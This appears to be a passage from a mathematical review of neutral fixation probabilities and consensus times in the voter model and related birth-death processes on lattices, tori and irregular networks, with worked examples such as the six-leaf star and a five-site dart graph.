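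Their model also lets the network change at every step, even in response to the current types, as long as each site keeps its degree. The weights in M depend only on degrees, so the expected value of M stays constant and the formula holds whenever consensus is certain. The network need not be connected at any one time. Rocha Avila, Dell and Lapinskas (2026), in *Temporal Conductance and Bounds on the Voter Model for Dynamic Networks*, consider a network whose sites are paired at random at each step, so that every site has one neighbour at a time. Every site can still influence every other over several steps, and the network reaches consensus. All degrees are 1, so n newcomers take over with probability n/N. If degrees vary over time, the weights in M vary too, and its expected value need not stay constant.

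### Copying that depends on numbers

A site switches type at rate f in the voter model and at rate f^q in the q-voter model, where f is the fraction of its neighbours with the other type. Agarwal, Simper and Durrett (2020) report in *The q-voter model on the torus* that Abrams and Strogatz introduced the q-voter model in 2003 to describe language death, and estimated q at 1.31 ± 0.25 from data on languages in 42 regions. A rare type spreads more slowly than in the voter model when q is above 1, and faster when q is below 1. In both cases the exact formula for the fixation probability fails, even though neither type has a built-in advantage.

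On four sites that are all neighbours, with q = 2, a lone newcomer switches at rate 1 because all its neighbours hold the other type. Each of the three residents has one newcomer among its three neighbours and switches at rate 1/9, or 1/3 in total. The newcomer's type therefore has probability 1/4 of gaining a second site before it disappears. With two sites each, both types are equally likely to take over, so a lone newcomer takes over with probability 1/8, half the neutral value of 1/4. Additivity fails, since two newcomers together take over with probability 1/2, four times the probability for one. If each founder had its own type, two founders would not reinforce each other as two founders of the same type do.

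On a large three-dimensional torus, even a tiny departure from q = 1 changes the outcome. Agarwal and colleagues let q approach 1 as the number of sites N grows, for instance with a difference of N^(−0.8). If q is slightly above 1, a type that starts with 40 per cent of the sites dies out with probability approaching 1, whereas under the voter model it would have a 40 per cent chance of taking over. If q is slightly below 1, the two types settle near equal shares and stay there for longer than any fixed power of N. Agarwal and colleagues also prove that the usual arrow diagram cannot reproduce rates that are a nonlinear function of f alone, so the ancestral walks cannot be used to solve the model exactly.

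### Copying in groups

Liu and Masuda (2023), in *Fixation dynamics on hypergraphs*, study populations that interact in groups of more than two. In one version of their model, a random individual picks one of its groups at random and converts all the other members to its own type. They solve the case of four or five sites in which every set of three sites forms a group. Without selection, their formulas give a lone newcomer a fixation probability of 1/4 on four sites and 1/5 on five. The probability is still 1/N even though several sites change at once, because types have no effect on who copies whom.

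In the other version, the individual converts its group only if its type has a majority there. A lone newcomer is never a majority in a group of three, so it cannot spread. With four sites, the fixation probabilities for one, two and three newcomers are 0, 1/2 and 1, whereas the n/N rule would give 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4.

Under the majority rule, fixation may also never happen. Liu and Masuda give an example with six sites and the groups {1, 2, 3}, {3, 4, 5}, {4, 5, 6} and {6, 1, 2}, where the newcomers start at sites 1 and 2. The newcomers at these sites always have a majority in both of their groups, and so do the residents at sites 4 and 5. Sites 3 and 6 each belong to one group with a newcomer majority and one with a resident majority, so they switch back and forth forever.

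## How drift spreads on a finite lattice, 1979 to 1989

On a torus of N sites, every site has the same number of neighbours, so a single newcomer takes over with probability 1/N in every dimension. But the dimension affects how the newcomer's type spreads and the time to takeover. Both depend on how often neighbours have different types, because a site changes type only when it copies a neighbour of the other type. Mathematicians first answered these questions for the infinite lattice, where a newcomer's type can last a long time but never takes over.

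### One newcomer on an infinite lattice

A newcomer's family is the set of sites that hold its type. The expected size of the family stays at 1, even though the family is certain to die out. Extinct families count as zero in this average, so if a fraction p of families last until time t, the average size of those that do is 1/p.

In one dimension the family always occupies an unbroken row of sites. At each end, the resident just outside joins the family at rate 1/2 and the newcomer just inside reverts at rate 1/2, so the row gains a site at rate 1 and loses one at rate 1, whatever its length. The row's length is a random walk that starts at 1, and the chance that it has not reached 0 by time t is about 1/√(πt) for large t.

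In two or more dimensions the family has an irregular shape, which affects how fast its size changes. Sawyer (1979) showed in *A limit theorem for patch sizes in a selectively-neutral migration model* that the average size of the block of relatives containing a given site grows like √t in one dimension, t/ln t in two and t in three or more (ln is the natural logarithm). A year later Bramson and Griffeath combined this theorem with a bound of their own to show that a single newcomer's family survives to time t with probability about ln t/(πt) in two dimensions and 1/(γt) in three or more, where γ is the chance that a random walk never returns to its starting point, 0.66 on the cubic lattice.

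| Population | Chance of surviving to time t | At t = 10,000 | Average size of a surviving family |
|---|---|---|---|
| One dimension | 1/√(πt) | 0.0056 | 177 |
| Two dimensions | ln t/(πt) | 0.00029 | 3,400 |
| Three dimensions | 1/(0.66t) | 0.00015 | 6,600 |
| Infinite, no network | 1/(1 + t) | 0.00010 | 10,001 |

The lattice formulas are approximations for large t, and the two-dimensional one is the roughest, because its relative error shrinks only like 1/ln t.

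The backward walks explain where these formulas come from. Start an ancestral walk at every site and let walks merge when they meet. The newcomer's family is alive at time t exactly when some walk stands on the newcomer's site after time t, so the survival probability p equals the density of walks that remain. van den Berg and Kesten (2000), in *Asymptotic Density in a Coalescing Random Walk Model*, describe a simple way to estimate this density. Walks disappear only by stepping onto a neighbouring walk, so p falls at a rate equal to the chance that a site and one particular neighbour are both occupied. If the two were independent, this chance would be p². But two walks that now stand side by side must have avoided each other until now, which multiplies the chance by γ. Hence

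dp/dt = −γp²,

and for large t the solution is 1/(γt). In two dimensions the chance of having avoided each other is not constant. It falls like π/ln t, which leads to ln t/(πt). Van den Berg and Kesten turned this estimate into a proof, in six or more dimensions, for a wider class of models in which walks may fail to merge when they meet.

In two or more dimensions, the size of a surviving family divided by its average has an approximately exponential distribution. Half of these families are smaller than 69 per cent of the average, and one in twenty is more than three times the average. Sawyer's blocks are twice as large on average as these families, because a given site is more likely to lie in a large family than in a small one. Bramson and Griffeath relied on Sawyer's theorem, whose proof gave little insight into why it holds. Cox and Perkins (2004), in *An application of the voter model–super-Brownian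 motion invariance principle*, obtained the exponential distribution without that theorem, by comparing the family with a population whose members reproduce independently and move at random. The total size of such a population follows a simple diffusion with a known exponential law.

By time t, a surviving family has spread over a distance of about √t. Merle (2006) used results of this kind in *Hitting Probability of a Distant Point for the Voter Model* to calculate the chance that the newcomer's type ever reaches a given distant site. On the cubic lattice, his formula gives about 0.5/r² for a site at distance r, or one in 200 for a site ten steps away.

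These estimates suggest how long a takeover lasts on a torus. The family has to grow to N sites, and its average size, 1/p, reaches N after a time that depends on the dimension. This time is N/γ, or about 1.5N, in three dimensions, about N ln N/π in two, and of order N² in one. At that point p is 1/N, which is the fixation probability.

A torus should resemble a well-mixed population when a family can spread across it while still occupying only a small fraction of the sites. The joined edges begin to affect a family once it has spread over a distance L, which takes a time of about L². On a cubic torus with L = 100, that is 10,000 time units, and a surviving family then has about 6,600 members scattered among a million sites. In one dimension, a family is an unbroken row, so it can spread around the ring only by filling it.

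### The complete graph

The complete graph is the comparison case. In *Voter Models on Heterogeneous Networks*, Sood, Antal and Redner (2007) give the voter model's solution on this graph before turning to other networks.

Let ρ be the newcomers' share. In each update it rises by 1/N with probability ρ(1 − ρ) and falls by 1/N with the same probability. There are N updates per unit of time, so the variance of the share grows at the rate

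N × 2ρ(1 − ρ) × 1/N² = 2ρ(1 − ρ)/N.

The Wright-Fisher diffusion Y has variance rate Y(1 − Y) and stops when it reaches 0 or 1. For large N, the share at time t therefore behaves like Y at time 2t/N. (The variance is twice the one Kimura used, because in this process individuals also differ in how long they last before they switch type.)

The mean consensus time T(ρ) follows from the same variance. One update later, the expected remaining time must be shorter by the length of an update. For large N this condition becomes

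[ρ(1 − ρ)/N] T″ = −1, with T(0) = T(1) = 0,

and the solution is

T(ρ) = N[(1 − ρ) ln(1/(1 − ρ)) + ρ ln(1/ρ)].

For N = 100, consensus takes about 69 time units from an even split and 33 from a 10 per cent share. For a single newcomer, the formula gives 5.6 and an exact count gives 5.1. They differ because the formula treats the share as continuous, which is a crude approximation when the minority is one individual.

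The average time for a single newcomer combines two very different outcomes. The 99 newcomers in 100 that fail last about 4 time units on average, while the one that succeeds takes about 98, or 99 in the version that Sood and colleagues use, where a site may pick itself. In general, a successful newcomer takes about N time units, and the average over all newcomers is only about ln N.

### Cox's theorem for the torus

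Cox (1989), in *Coalescing Random Walks and Voter Model Consensus Times on the Torus*, determined how the consensus time grows with the size of the torus. Visonà (2020), in *Duality and Scaling Properties of Coalescing Random Walks and Voter Model*, goes through the proofs. The time scale s is

- L² in one dimension,
- L² ln L in two,
- L^d in three or more.

Ancestral walks that start from every site take an average time of about G × s to merge into one. The constant G is 1/6 in one dimension and 2/π in two. In three or more dimensions, it is 1/γ, the average number of times a random walk visits its starting point, which is 1.516 for the cubic lattice.

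This merging time is also the time a successful newcomer needs. The newcomer at site x has taken over by time t exactly when all the walks have merged by then and the last one stands on x. All sites of a torus are alike, so the last walk is equally likely to be on any of them, however long the merging took. The takeover time of a successful newcomer therefore has exactly the same distribution as the merging time. For a million sites, the averages are approximately these:

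| Network | Mean time for a successful newcomer |
|---|---|
| Complete graph | 1.0 million |
| Cubic torus, 100 × 100 × 100 | 1.5 million |
| Square torus, 1,000 × 1,000 | 4.4 million |
| Ring | 167 billion |

In two or more dimensions, Cox proved much more than an average. Suppose that each site independently starts with type A with probability θ. As the torus grows, the share of A's at time t behaves like the Wright-Fisher diffusion Y at time 2t/(Gs), started from θ. On the complete graph the corresponding time was 2t/N. The torus therefore drifts like a complete graph with Gs individuals in place of N, and one can read its mean consensus time off the formula for the complete graph:

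Gs × [(1 − θ) ln(1/(1 − θ)) + θ ln(1/θ)].

From an even split, this is about 1.05 million time units on the cubic torus in the table and 3.0 million on the square one. (Visonà prints the mean as Gs[1 + θ ln θ + (1 − θ) ln(1 − θ)]. This cannot be right, because it gives a positive time at θ = 0, where everyone already agrees. The sum that leads to it should contain 1 − θ^k − (1 − θ)^k in place of θ^k + (1 − θ)^k.)

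The constant for three dimensions, 1.516, comes from how often neighbours disagree. The share ρ changes only when a site copies an unlike neighbour. On the complete graph, two neighbours disagree with probability 2ρ(1 − ρ). In the voter equilibrium on the cubic lattice, they disagree 0.66 times as often, so drift is 0.66 times as fast and takes 1.516 times as long.

This explanation assumes that the torus looks locally like the equilibrium of the infinite lattice, which Visonà proves for three or more dimensions. At a time comparable with N, the types in any small region have nearly the same joint distribution as in the infinite-lattice equilibrium whose density is the current share of A's. The share drifts slowly enough for the local pattern to adjust to it. A rare type on a large cubic torus is therefore as clustered as it is in the infinite-lattice equilibrium.

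### Why the share follows the diffusion

The proof follows the ancestral walks. Two walks that start far apart on a cubic torus of side L take an average time of order L³ to meet. After a time somewhat longer than L², each walk could be almost anywhere, regardless of where it started. The walks therefore have time to spread over the whole torus many times before they meet, and if they have not met yet, their chance of meeting in the next stretch of time is the same as it was before. A waiting time with this property has an exponential distribution.

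In three dimensions, the mean meeting time of two walks can be calculated from the difference between their positions. This difference jumps at rate 2, and once the walks have mixed, each jump lands on zero with probability 1/N. The difference often returns to zero soon after a visit, so the landings come in clusters, with 1.516 landings per cluster on average. Only the first landing in each cluster counts as a meeting, so the mean meeting time is 1.516N/2, or 0.758N. In two dimensions the difference returns more often, about (2/π) ln L times before it has wandered over the whole torus, so the mean is L² ln L/π. Beltrán, Chavez and Landim (2018) state both values in *From Coalescing Random Walks on a Torus to Kingman's Coalescent*.

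With k walks there are k(k − 1)/2 pairs, and each pair meets at the same rate. If time is measured in units of a pair's mean meeting time, the number of walks falls from k to k − 1 at rate k(k − 1)/2. This process is Kingman's coalescent, which *On the Genealogy of Large Populations* introduced in 1982 to describe the family relationships among individuals drawn from a large population with no lattice. It applies to the torus because when two walks merge, the others are probably still far apart, so the same argument applies to the walks that remain.

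In the coalescent, the step from k walks to k − 1 takes 2/(k(k − 1)) mean meeting times on average. The step from three walks to two therefore takes a third of a mean meeting time, and the step from two to one takes a full one. Even from an unlimited number of walks, all the steps together take two mean meeting times, which is exactly Gs. The wait for the last two ancestral lines to merge thus accounts for half the average time a newcomer takes to fill the torus.

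The beginning needs separate treatment because walks that start from every site are not far apart. Cox showed that this crowded phase takes a negligible part of the total time. In three or more dimensions, the average number of walks left at time t is at most a constant times N/t, or a constant if that is larger. So after any small fixed fraction of the time scale, the average number left is bounded, whatever the size of the torus. *On the coalescence time of reversible random walks* (2010) points out that Cox's argument here is very specific to tori, and gives one that holds on many other networks.

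*Mean Field Behavior during the Big Bang Regime for Coalescing Random Walks* (2021) gives a more exact account of the crowded phase. On suitable symmetric networks, between the time the walks have mixed and the time they have all merged, the fraction of sites with a walk is about

2 × (mean meeting time)/(N t).

On a cubic torus, the fraction of walks remaining at time t is 1.516/t, the same as the survival probability 1/(γt) on the infinite lattice. With a million sites, about 150 walks remain at time 10,000, which is 1 per cent of the number of sites.

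Beltrán and colleagues proved in 2018 that the whole history of the number of walks, and not only the time of the last merger, converges to Kingman's coalescent. The proof is difficult because walks can merge only when two of them are neighbours, which is rare, and the merger rate is then far above its long-run average. The researchers showed that one can still replace this irregular rate with its average, which depends only on how many walks remain.

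The link from the coalescent to the diffusion goes through the moments of the share. The average of the share's m-th power is the chance that m randomly chosen sites all hold A. This happens if all their ancestors held A, which has probability θ^j if there are j distinct ancestors. The diffusion's moments have the same form, with j again following Kingman's coalescent, and the moments determine the distribution. For m = 2 the calculation gives the variance of the share at time t:

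θ(1 − θ) × (1 − e^(−t/M)),

where M is the mean meeting time. On a cubic torus of a million sites, M is about 758,000. If half the sites start with A, the standard deviation of the share after 75,800 time units is about 15 percentage points.

### The ring

On any regular graph, each change adds or removes one newcomer with equal probability. The number of newcomers therefore follows the same random walk on every such graph, and only the time between changes differs. A run that starts with one newcomer and ends with N takes (N² − 1)/3 changes on average, or 3,333 for N = 100.

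On the ring, the newcomers always form a single arc, and nothing happens except at its two ends. The arc grows at rate 1 and shrinks at rate 1, so there are two changes per time unit, however many newcomers there are. A successful newcomer therefore needs

(N² − 1)/6

time units on average, or about 1,667 for N = 100. On the complete graph, the same 3,333 changes take only about 98 time units. When the population is evenly split, changes there come at a rate of about 50 per time unit, 25 times as fast as on the ring.

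| N = 100 | Ring | Complete graph |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of taking over | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Mean time, successful newcomers | 1,667 | 98 |
| Mean time, failed newcomers | 33 | 4 |
| Mean time, all newcomers | 49.5 | 5.1 |

Hathcock and Strogatz (2019), in *Fitness dependence of the fixation-time distribution for evolutionary dynamics on graphs*, calculated the whole distribution of the takeover time on the ring. They used birth-death updating, which coincides with the voter model in the neutral case because every site has two neighbours. The distribution has a long right tail, with a skewness of about 1.81 for large N, because a successful arc sometimes shrinks almost to nothing before growing again. Kingman's coalescent gives a similar skewness for the complete graph, 1.67. A single takeover time may therefore lie far from the mean on either network.

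The share of newcomers on a ring does not follow the Wright-Fisher diffusion, even for large N, because the speed of drift depends on how the newcomers are arranged as well as on their share. If 50 newcomers among 100 sites form one arc, sites change at a rate of two per time unit. If newcomers and residents alternate, every site disagrees with both its neighbours, and the rate is 100. On a torus of two or more dimensions, the effect of the starting arrangement wears off within a time of about L², which is short compared with the consensus time. On the ring, the consensus time is also about L², so the arrangement matters throughout.

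The two-dimensional torus is a borderline case. Its consensus time divided by L² grows only like ln L, so the torus must be very large before the diffusion describes it well. For L = 100, a successful newcomer needs about 2.9 L² on average to take over, compared with about 150 L² on a cubic torus with the same side.

### A fixed starting share and a single newcomer

Cox's theorem keeps the starting share θ fixed while the torus grows. A single newcomer has a share of 1/N, which tends to zero, and a Wright-Fisher diffusion that starts at 0 stays there. The limiting fixation probability of zero is correct, since the true probability is 1/N, but uninformative. The limit also doesn't describe the early changes in the size of the newcomer's family, which happen one site at a time at a rate that depends on the local structure of the lattice.

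In two or more dimensions, the diffusion still describes the later part of a successful invasion, whatever shape the newcomer's family has by then, because the walks' positions become almost independent of where they started long before they meet. On a torus of a million sites, the family reaches 10,000 sites, or 1 per cent of the total, with probability 1/10,000, by the same fair-game argument as before. From there it takes over with probability 1/100, so its overall chance is one in a million, as the fair-game argument requires.

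The exact formula makes this division unnecessary in the neutral case, but the division matters when payoffs affect copying. A limit theorem guarantees only that the error in a fixation probability tends to zero as N grows. An error of 0.001 may be harmless when the starting share is one half, but for a single newcomer in a population of 10,000 it would be ten times the neutral probability. Showing that selection raises the chance of fixation from a fixed starting share therefore does not prove that it lifts a lone cooperator's chance above 1/N.

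## Networks whose members have unequal numbers of neighbours, 2005 to 2026

On a torus every site has the same number of neighbours, so a link between unlike sites is equally likely to change either end, whether sites copy a random neighbour or impose their own type on one. The choice between these rules matters when sites have different numbers of neighbours, as two groups found in 2005. The physicists Suchecki, Eguíluz and San Miguel pointed out that the voter model does not keep the expected share of a type constant on an irregular network. Lieberman, Hauert and Nowak, who worked on evolution, proved that under birth-death updating a network gives the same fixation probability as a well-mixed population if every site faces replacement at the same rate.

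In *Evolutionary dynamics on degree-heterogeneous graphs* (2006), Antal, Redner and Sood studied both rules and a third, and asked how an invader's fixation probability depends on the site where it starts. Sood and colleagues later worked out the full theory.

### Three rules for one link

Suppose neighbouring sites x and y have degrees k_x and k_y, and x holds type A while y holds type B. Each site acts once per unit of time on average.

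- Under the voter model, y copies x at rate 1/k_y, and x copies y at rate 1/k_x.
- Under neutral birth-death updating, x places an offspring on y at rate 1/k_x, and y places one on x at rate 1/k_y.
- Under link dynamics, the third rule, each step picks a random link and then a random end of it, which copies the other end. A spreads to y as often as B spreads to x.

As before, the aim is to give every site a weight such that the expected total weight of the A sites stays constant. On this link, gains and losses cancel if

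(weight of y) × (rate at which A spreads to y) = (weight of x) × (rate at which B spreads to x).

For the voter model, a weight equal to the degree makes both sides 1. For birth-death updating, a weight of 1/k makes both sides 1/(k_x k_y). Under link dynamics the two rates are equal, so all the weights are equal. The share weighted in this way therefore stays constant on average under each rule, and by the same fair-game argument as before, a newcomer's fixation probability is its site's share of the total weight.

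| Rule | Weight of a site with k neighbours | Fixation probability of a newcomer there |
|---|---|---|
| Voter model | k | k / (sum of all degrees) |
| Link dynamics | 1 | 1/N |
| Birth-death | 1/k | (1/k) / (sum of 1/k over all sites) |

On a path of four sites, a single invader under the voter model has a fixation probability of 1/6 if it starts at an end and 1/3 if it starts at a middle site. Under birth-death updating, the probability is 1/3 from an end and 1/6 from a middle site.

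Antal and colleagues explain the contrast by which event is likely to happen first. In the voter model, if a newcomer has many neighbours, one of them will probably copy it before it copies any of them. Under birth-death updating, any of those neighbours can replace the newcomer with its offspring, and one probably will before the newcomer reproduces.

Svoboda, Joshi and colleagues (2024) prove in *Amplifiers of selection for the Moran process* that the formulas still hold when some links are stronger than others, if the degree of a site means the total strength of its links. According to Allen, Sample and colleagues (2021), in *Fixation probabilities in graph-structured populations under weak selection*, birth-death updating on a network with one-way links appears to have no explicit formula, but one can find the fixation probabilities for all N sites by solving a system of linear equations.

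### A star with six leaves

A star has one hub, which neighbours every other site, and leaves whose only neighbour is the hub. With six leaves, the hub has degree 6 and each leaf has degree 1, so the degrees add up to 12. The inverse degrees are 1/6 for the hub and 1 for each leaf, and they add up to 37/6.

| Rule | Newcomer at the hub | Newcomer at a given leaf |
|---|---|---|
| Voter model | 1/2 | 1/12 |
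| Link dynamics | 1/7 | 1/7 |
| Birth-death | 1/37 | 6/37 |

The fixation probabilities of the seven sites add up to 1 in every row, so their average is always 1/7. But an invader at the hub is 18 times as likely to take over under the voter model as under birth-death updating. With 100 leaves, its chance would be 1/2 under the voter model and 1/10,001 under birth-death updating.

Much of the difference arises at the first change. Under the voter model, the hub copies a leaf at rate 1, and each of the six leaves copies the hub at rate 1. A newcomer at the hub therefore has probability 6/7 of spreading before it disappears. Under birth-death updating, the hub reproduces at rate 1, and each of the six leaves places offspring on the hub at rate 1, so the probability is 1/7.

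These two probabilities add up to 1 for a neutral newcomer at any site of any network, because switching from one rule to the other exchanges the rates at which the newcomer spreads and disappears. Therefore, no site can exceed the well-mixed value of 1/2 under both rules. Svoboda and colleagues prove the corresponding statement for newcomers with an advantage.

Under birth-death updating, the hub's occupant is also replaced most often, six times per unit of time, while a leaf's occupant is replaced once every six units. Brewster, Lippner and colleagues (2026), in *Fixation location in structured populations*, asked which site holds the last resident when a newcomer takes over. On a star it is always a leaf. If the hub still holds a resident, that resident has either been there from the start or descends from one on a leaf. No leaf can have changed to a newcomer while that resident held the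 hub, so at least one leaf still holds a resident too. On nearly all small undirected networks with unequal replacement rates, the last resident also tends to be at a site with a low rate.

### How long consensus takes

Degrees affect the speed of drift as well as its outcome. To calculate the speed for the voter model, Sood and colleagues assume that the degrees of neighbouring sites are independent. A random neighbour of any site then has degree k with probability proportional to k times the number of sites of degree k. The chance that this neighbour holds A is therefore ω, the degree-weighted share of A, whichever site is copying.

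Among sites of any given degree, the share of A moves towards ω at rate 1, so within a few units of time all degrees have nearly the same share. From then on, each site switches type at an average rate of 2ω(1 − ω). A switch at a site with k neighbours changes ω by k/(Nμ1), where μ1 is the average degree. Squaring these changes and adding them over all sites gives the variance of ω per unit of time,

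2ω(1 − ω) × μ2/(N μ1²),

where μ2 is the average of the squared degree. On the complete graph the variance was 2ρ(1 − ρ)/N. The network therefore drifts like a well-mixed population of size

N μ1²/μ2,

and putting this number in place of N in the formula for the complete graph gives the mean consensus time.

Since μ2 is never smaller than μ1², unequal degrees speed up drift in the voter model. If half the sites have two neighbours and half have six, μ1 is 4 and μ2 is 20, so the effective size is 0.8N. The effect can be far larger on networks with a power-law degree distribution, where the fraction of sites with k neighbours is proportional to k^(−ν). If ν lies between 2 and 3, μ2 grows without limit as the network grows, and the consensus time grows only as N^(2(ν−2)/(ν−1)). For ν = 2.5 the exponent is 2/3, so a network with a thousand times as many sites takes about a hundred times as long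 to reach consensus.

Sood and colleagues tested these predictions by simulation on randomly wired networks with ν from 2.1 to 2.9. For each data point they generated 100 networks and ran the voter model ten times on each, and the consensus times grew with N as predicted. The predictions assume that the degrees of neighbours are uncorrelated, so they also tried networks grown by adding sites one at a time, where those degrees are correlated. The consensus times differed by less than 15 per cent. In one run on 200,000 sites, all the sites with above-average degree started with one type and the rest with the other. The share of each type became similar across sites of different degrees within 1.8 time units, while consensus took 1,742.

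For birth-death updating, the same approximation gives an effective size of N × μ1 × (the average of 1/k), which is at least N. On a power-law network of 10,000 sites with ν = 2.5, the effective size was about 1,200 for the voter model and 15,000 for birth-death updating, so drift is more than ten times as fast under the voter model.

The star is a severe test of the voter-model formula, since all the neighbours of a leaf have the highest degree and all the neighbours of the hub have the lowest. For n leaves, the formula gives an effective size of 4n/(n + 1), which agrees with a separate calculation that Sood and colleagues made for complete bipartite graphs. They conclude from this that the time to consensus does not grow with n, but it actually grows like ln n, which is still very short. With 1,000 leaves, the formula predicts a mean of at most 2.8 time units. If each type starts on 500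 leaves, however, every leaf of the losing type has to copy the hub at least once, which takes about 6.8 units on average.

The birth-death formula is much less accurate on the star. With 100 leaves, it gives an effective size of about 200, whereas the same calculation with the star's actual replacement rates gives about 9,900. Under birth-death updating, the rate at which a site is replaced depends on its neighbours' degrees, which the assumption of independence gets wrong. The voter model is less sensitive to this error because each site copies once per unit of time, whatever its neighbours' degrees.

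Neither formula accounts for communities. Sood and colleagues consider two groups of 10,000 sites, with every site linked to all the others in its group. When each site had 100 links to the other group, the shares in the two groups became equal after about 100 time units and then drifted together until consensus after 6,437. With one such link per site, the two shares wandered almost independently. The degrees are nearly equal in both cases, so the effective size calculated from them is the same.

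The effective size also sets how strong selection must be to outweigh drift. If a newcomer's type has a small constant advantage s, whoever its neighbours are, selection outweighs drift when s is well above one divided by the effective size. Drift can therefore dominate in a much larger population if its degrees are very unequal. When selection dominates, an advantageous newcomer at a random site in the voter model has μ1²/μ2 times the chance of fixation it would have on a regular graph. Its chance is lower because most sites have few neighbours, and a newcomer there is soon overwritten by a better-connected neighbour's type. Antal and colleagues show that under link dynamics, by contrast, the fixation probability depends only on s, N and the number of newcomers.

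Kuo, Nombela-Arrieta and Carja (2024), in *A theory of evolutionary dynamics on any complex population structure*, obtained the same factor for death-birth updating by a more general method that allows neighbours' degrees to be correlated. They compared their approximations with up to a million simulation runs on each kind of network. Under death-birth updating, how nodes of different degrees are connected affects the fixation probability only at order s², so the degree distribution is enough for small s. More generally, however, networks with identical degrees but different wiring can have very different fixation probabilities.

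### Mixing the two rules

Real populations may not strictly follow either rule. In 2013, Zukewich and co-authors combined the two rules for games by choosing at random which one to apply at each step. Two papers, from 2025 and 2026, study this mixture on arbitrary networks. In the neutral case, if both rules are equally likely, a newcomer takes over with probability exactly 1/N from any starting site on any connected undirected network.

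The proof takes one line. On a link between an A site x and a B site y, a step makes A spread to y with probability

½ × 1/(N k_x) + ½ × 1/(N k_y),

where the first term comes from birth-death updating and the second from death-birth updating. The chance that B spreads to x is the same sum with the terms in the opposite order. The number of A sites is therefore as likely to rise as to fall, just as in a well-mixed population, and n newcomers take over with probability n/N wherever they start.

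Brewster, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Mixed Birth-death/death-Birth Moran Process*, give an example with five sites. Site 1 is a neighbour of all the others, site 2 is also a neighbour of sites 3 and 4, and there are no other links.

| Site | Degree | Death-birth (voter model) | Birth-death | Equal mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1/3 = 0.333 | 3/31 = 0.097 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 3 | 1/4 = 0.250 | 4/31 = 0.129 | 0.2 |
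| 3 and 4 | 2 | 1/6 = 0.167 | 6/31 = 0.194 | 0.2 |
| 5 | 1 | 1/12 = 0.083 | 12/31 = 0.387 | 0.2 |

At sites 3 and 4, a newcomer has a better chance under the equal mixture than under either rule alone. This happens at any site whose degree is between the harmonic mean of the degrees (1.94 here) and their average (2.4 here). The harmonic mean is one divided by the average of 1/k, where k is a site's degree.

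The opposite never happens. Svoboda and colleagues proved in 2024 that no starting site gives a neutral newcomer a chance above 1/N under both rules. If one multiplies a site's two chances, its degree cancels, which leaves

1 / [(sum of all degrees) × (sum of 1/k over all sites)].

By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the product of the two sums is at least N², with equality only if all degrees are equal. On an irregular network, the product of the two chances is therefore less than 1/N², so at least one of them is less than 1/N. In the five-site example the product is 1/31 at every site, and on the star with six leaves it is 1/74.

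The theorem covers single newcomers and does not hold for two. Newcomers at sites 1 and 5 of the same five-site network, known as the dart graph, take over with probability 0.417 under death-birth updating and 0.484 under birth-death updating, compared with 0.4 for two newcomers in a well-mixed population of five. The pair does better under both rules because site 1 is a very good starting site under one and site 5 under the other. The theorem also does not hold for an advantageous newcomer at a random site. Svoboda and colleagues constructed large networks that raise such a newcomer's average chance under both rules when its fitness is up to 1.2 times that of the residents.

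Unequal mixtures have a simple formula if only two degrees occur in the network. Let a fraction m of the steps be death-birth steps, and let the network have n1 sites of degree k1 and n2 sites of a higher degree k2. Links between sites of equal degree are balanced already. On a link between unequal ones, the higher-degree site overwrites the other at a rate proportional to m/k1 + (1 − m)/k2, and the other overwrites it at a rate proportional to m/k2 + (1 − m)/k1. A site of degree k2 must therefore have

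R = [m k2 + (1 − m) k1] / [m k1 + (1 − m) k2]

times the weight of a site of degree k1. A newcomer takes over with probability 1/(n1 + n2 R) from a low-degree site and R/(n1 + n2 R) from a high-degree one. For the star with six leaves this gives:

| Share of death-birth steps | Newcomer at the hub | Newcomer at a given leaf |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.027 | 0.162 |
| 1/4 | 0.073 | 0.154 |
| 1/2 | 0.143 | 0.143 |
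| 3/4 | 0.260 | 0.123 |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.083 |

In *Mixed updating in structured populations*, Brewster, Huang and colleagues (2026) prove that on every network whose sites have only two different degrees, an invader's fixation probability rises steadily from high-degree sites and falls steadily from low-degree ones as the share of death-birth steps grows. On the star, the hub's fixation probability is almost ten times as sensitive to the mixture near pure death-birth updating as near pure birth-death updating, so making a tenth of the steps birth-death lowers it from 0.5 to 0.38.

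On graphs with three or more distinct degrees, weights that balance every link may not exist, and an invader's fixation probability can rise and then fall as the share of death-birth steps increases. On a seven-site star with two extra links, for example, an invader starting at one particular site has a fixation probability below 1/7 under each pure rule. The probability climbs above 1/7 just before the share of death-birth steps reaches one half, and returns to 1/7 at one half.

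The time to fixation can also rise and then fall as the mixture changes. With an equal mixture on any network, a neutral newcomer that reaches fixation takes at most N⁵/4 steps on average.

### Where newcomers arise

All the averages so far assume that a newcomer is equally likely to appear at any site, which makes the mean fixation probability 1/N for every rule and every connected undirected network. If new types instead come from mutations at birth, they appear more often at sites whose occupants are replaced more often, and the mean can differ from 1/N.

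This matters for Kimura's result that the rate K at which a population accumulates neutral mutations does not depend on its size. If each offspring carries a new neutral mutation with probability u, and a generation is N births, then Nu mutations appear per generation. Each takes over with probability 1/N, so K = Nu × 1/N = u. This result supports the molecular clock, the method of dating evolutionary events by counting the genetic differences that have accumulated since.

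Allen, Sample and colleagues (2015), in *The Molecular Clock of Neutral Evolution Can Be Accelerated or Slowed*, showed that the equality can fail on a network. Take birth-death updating on the star with six leaves. In seven births, the hub receives six newborns on average and the leaves together receive one. A mutation therefore arises at the hub with probability 6/7 and at each leaf with probability 1/42. Its mean chance of taking over is

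6/7 × 1/37 + 6 × 1/42 × 6/37 = 12/259,

or 0.046, compared with 1/7 = 0.143. Multiplying by 7u gives K = 12u/37, or about 0.32u. Neutral mutations accumulate at a third of the rate in Kimura's rule because most of them arise at the site where they are most likely to disappear.

The rule K = u holds under the voter model because every site changes occupant equally often, so new mutants are spread evenly across sites. It also holds under link dynamics and the equal mixture, where sites change occupant at different rates but a new mutant has the same 1/N chance of fixation at every site. K differs from u only if both the rate of new mutations and the chance of fixation vary between sites. It is greater than u if the two are positively correlated and less than u if they are negatively correlated.

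Under birth-death updating on an undirected network, K can never exceed u. The mean chance of a mutation that appears at birth is

[sum over all links of 2/(k_x k_y)] / [N × (sum of 1/k over all sites)].

For any two degrees, 2/(k_x k_y) is at most 1/k_x² + 1/k_y². When the right-hand side is summed over all links, a site with k links contributes 1/k² for each link, or 1/k in total. The sum of 2/(k_x k_y) over links is therefore at most the sum of 1/k over sites, so the mean fixation probability is at most 1/N, with equality only if all degrees are the same. The 2015 paper proves the same bound for every structure in which all sites have the same birth rate, including those with one-way links.

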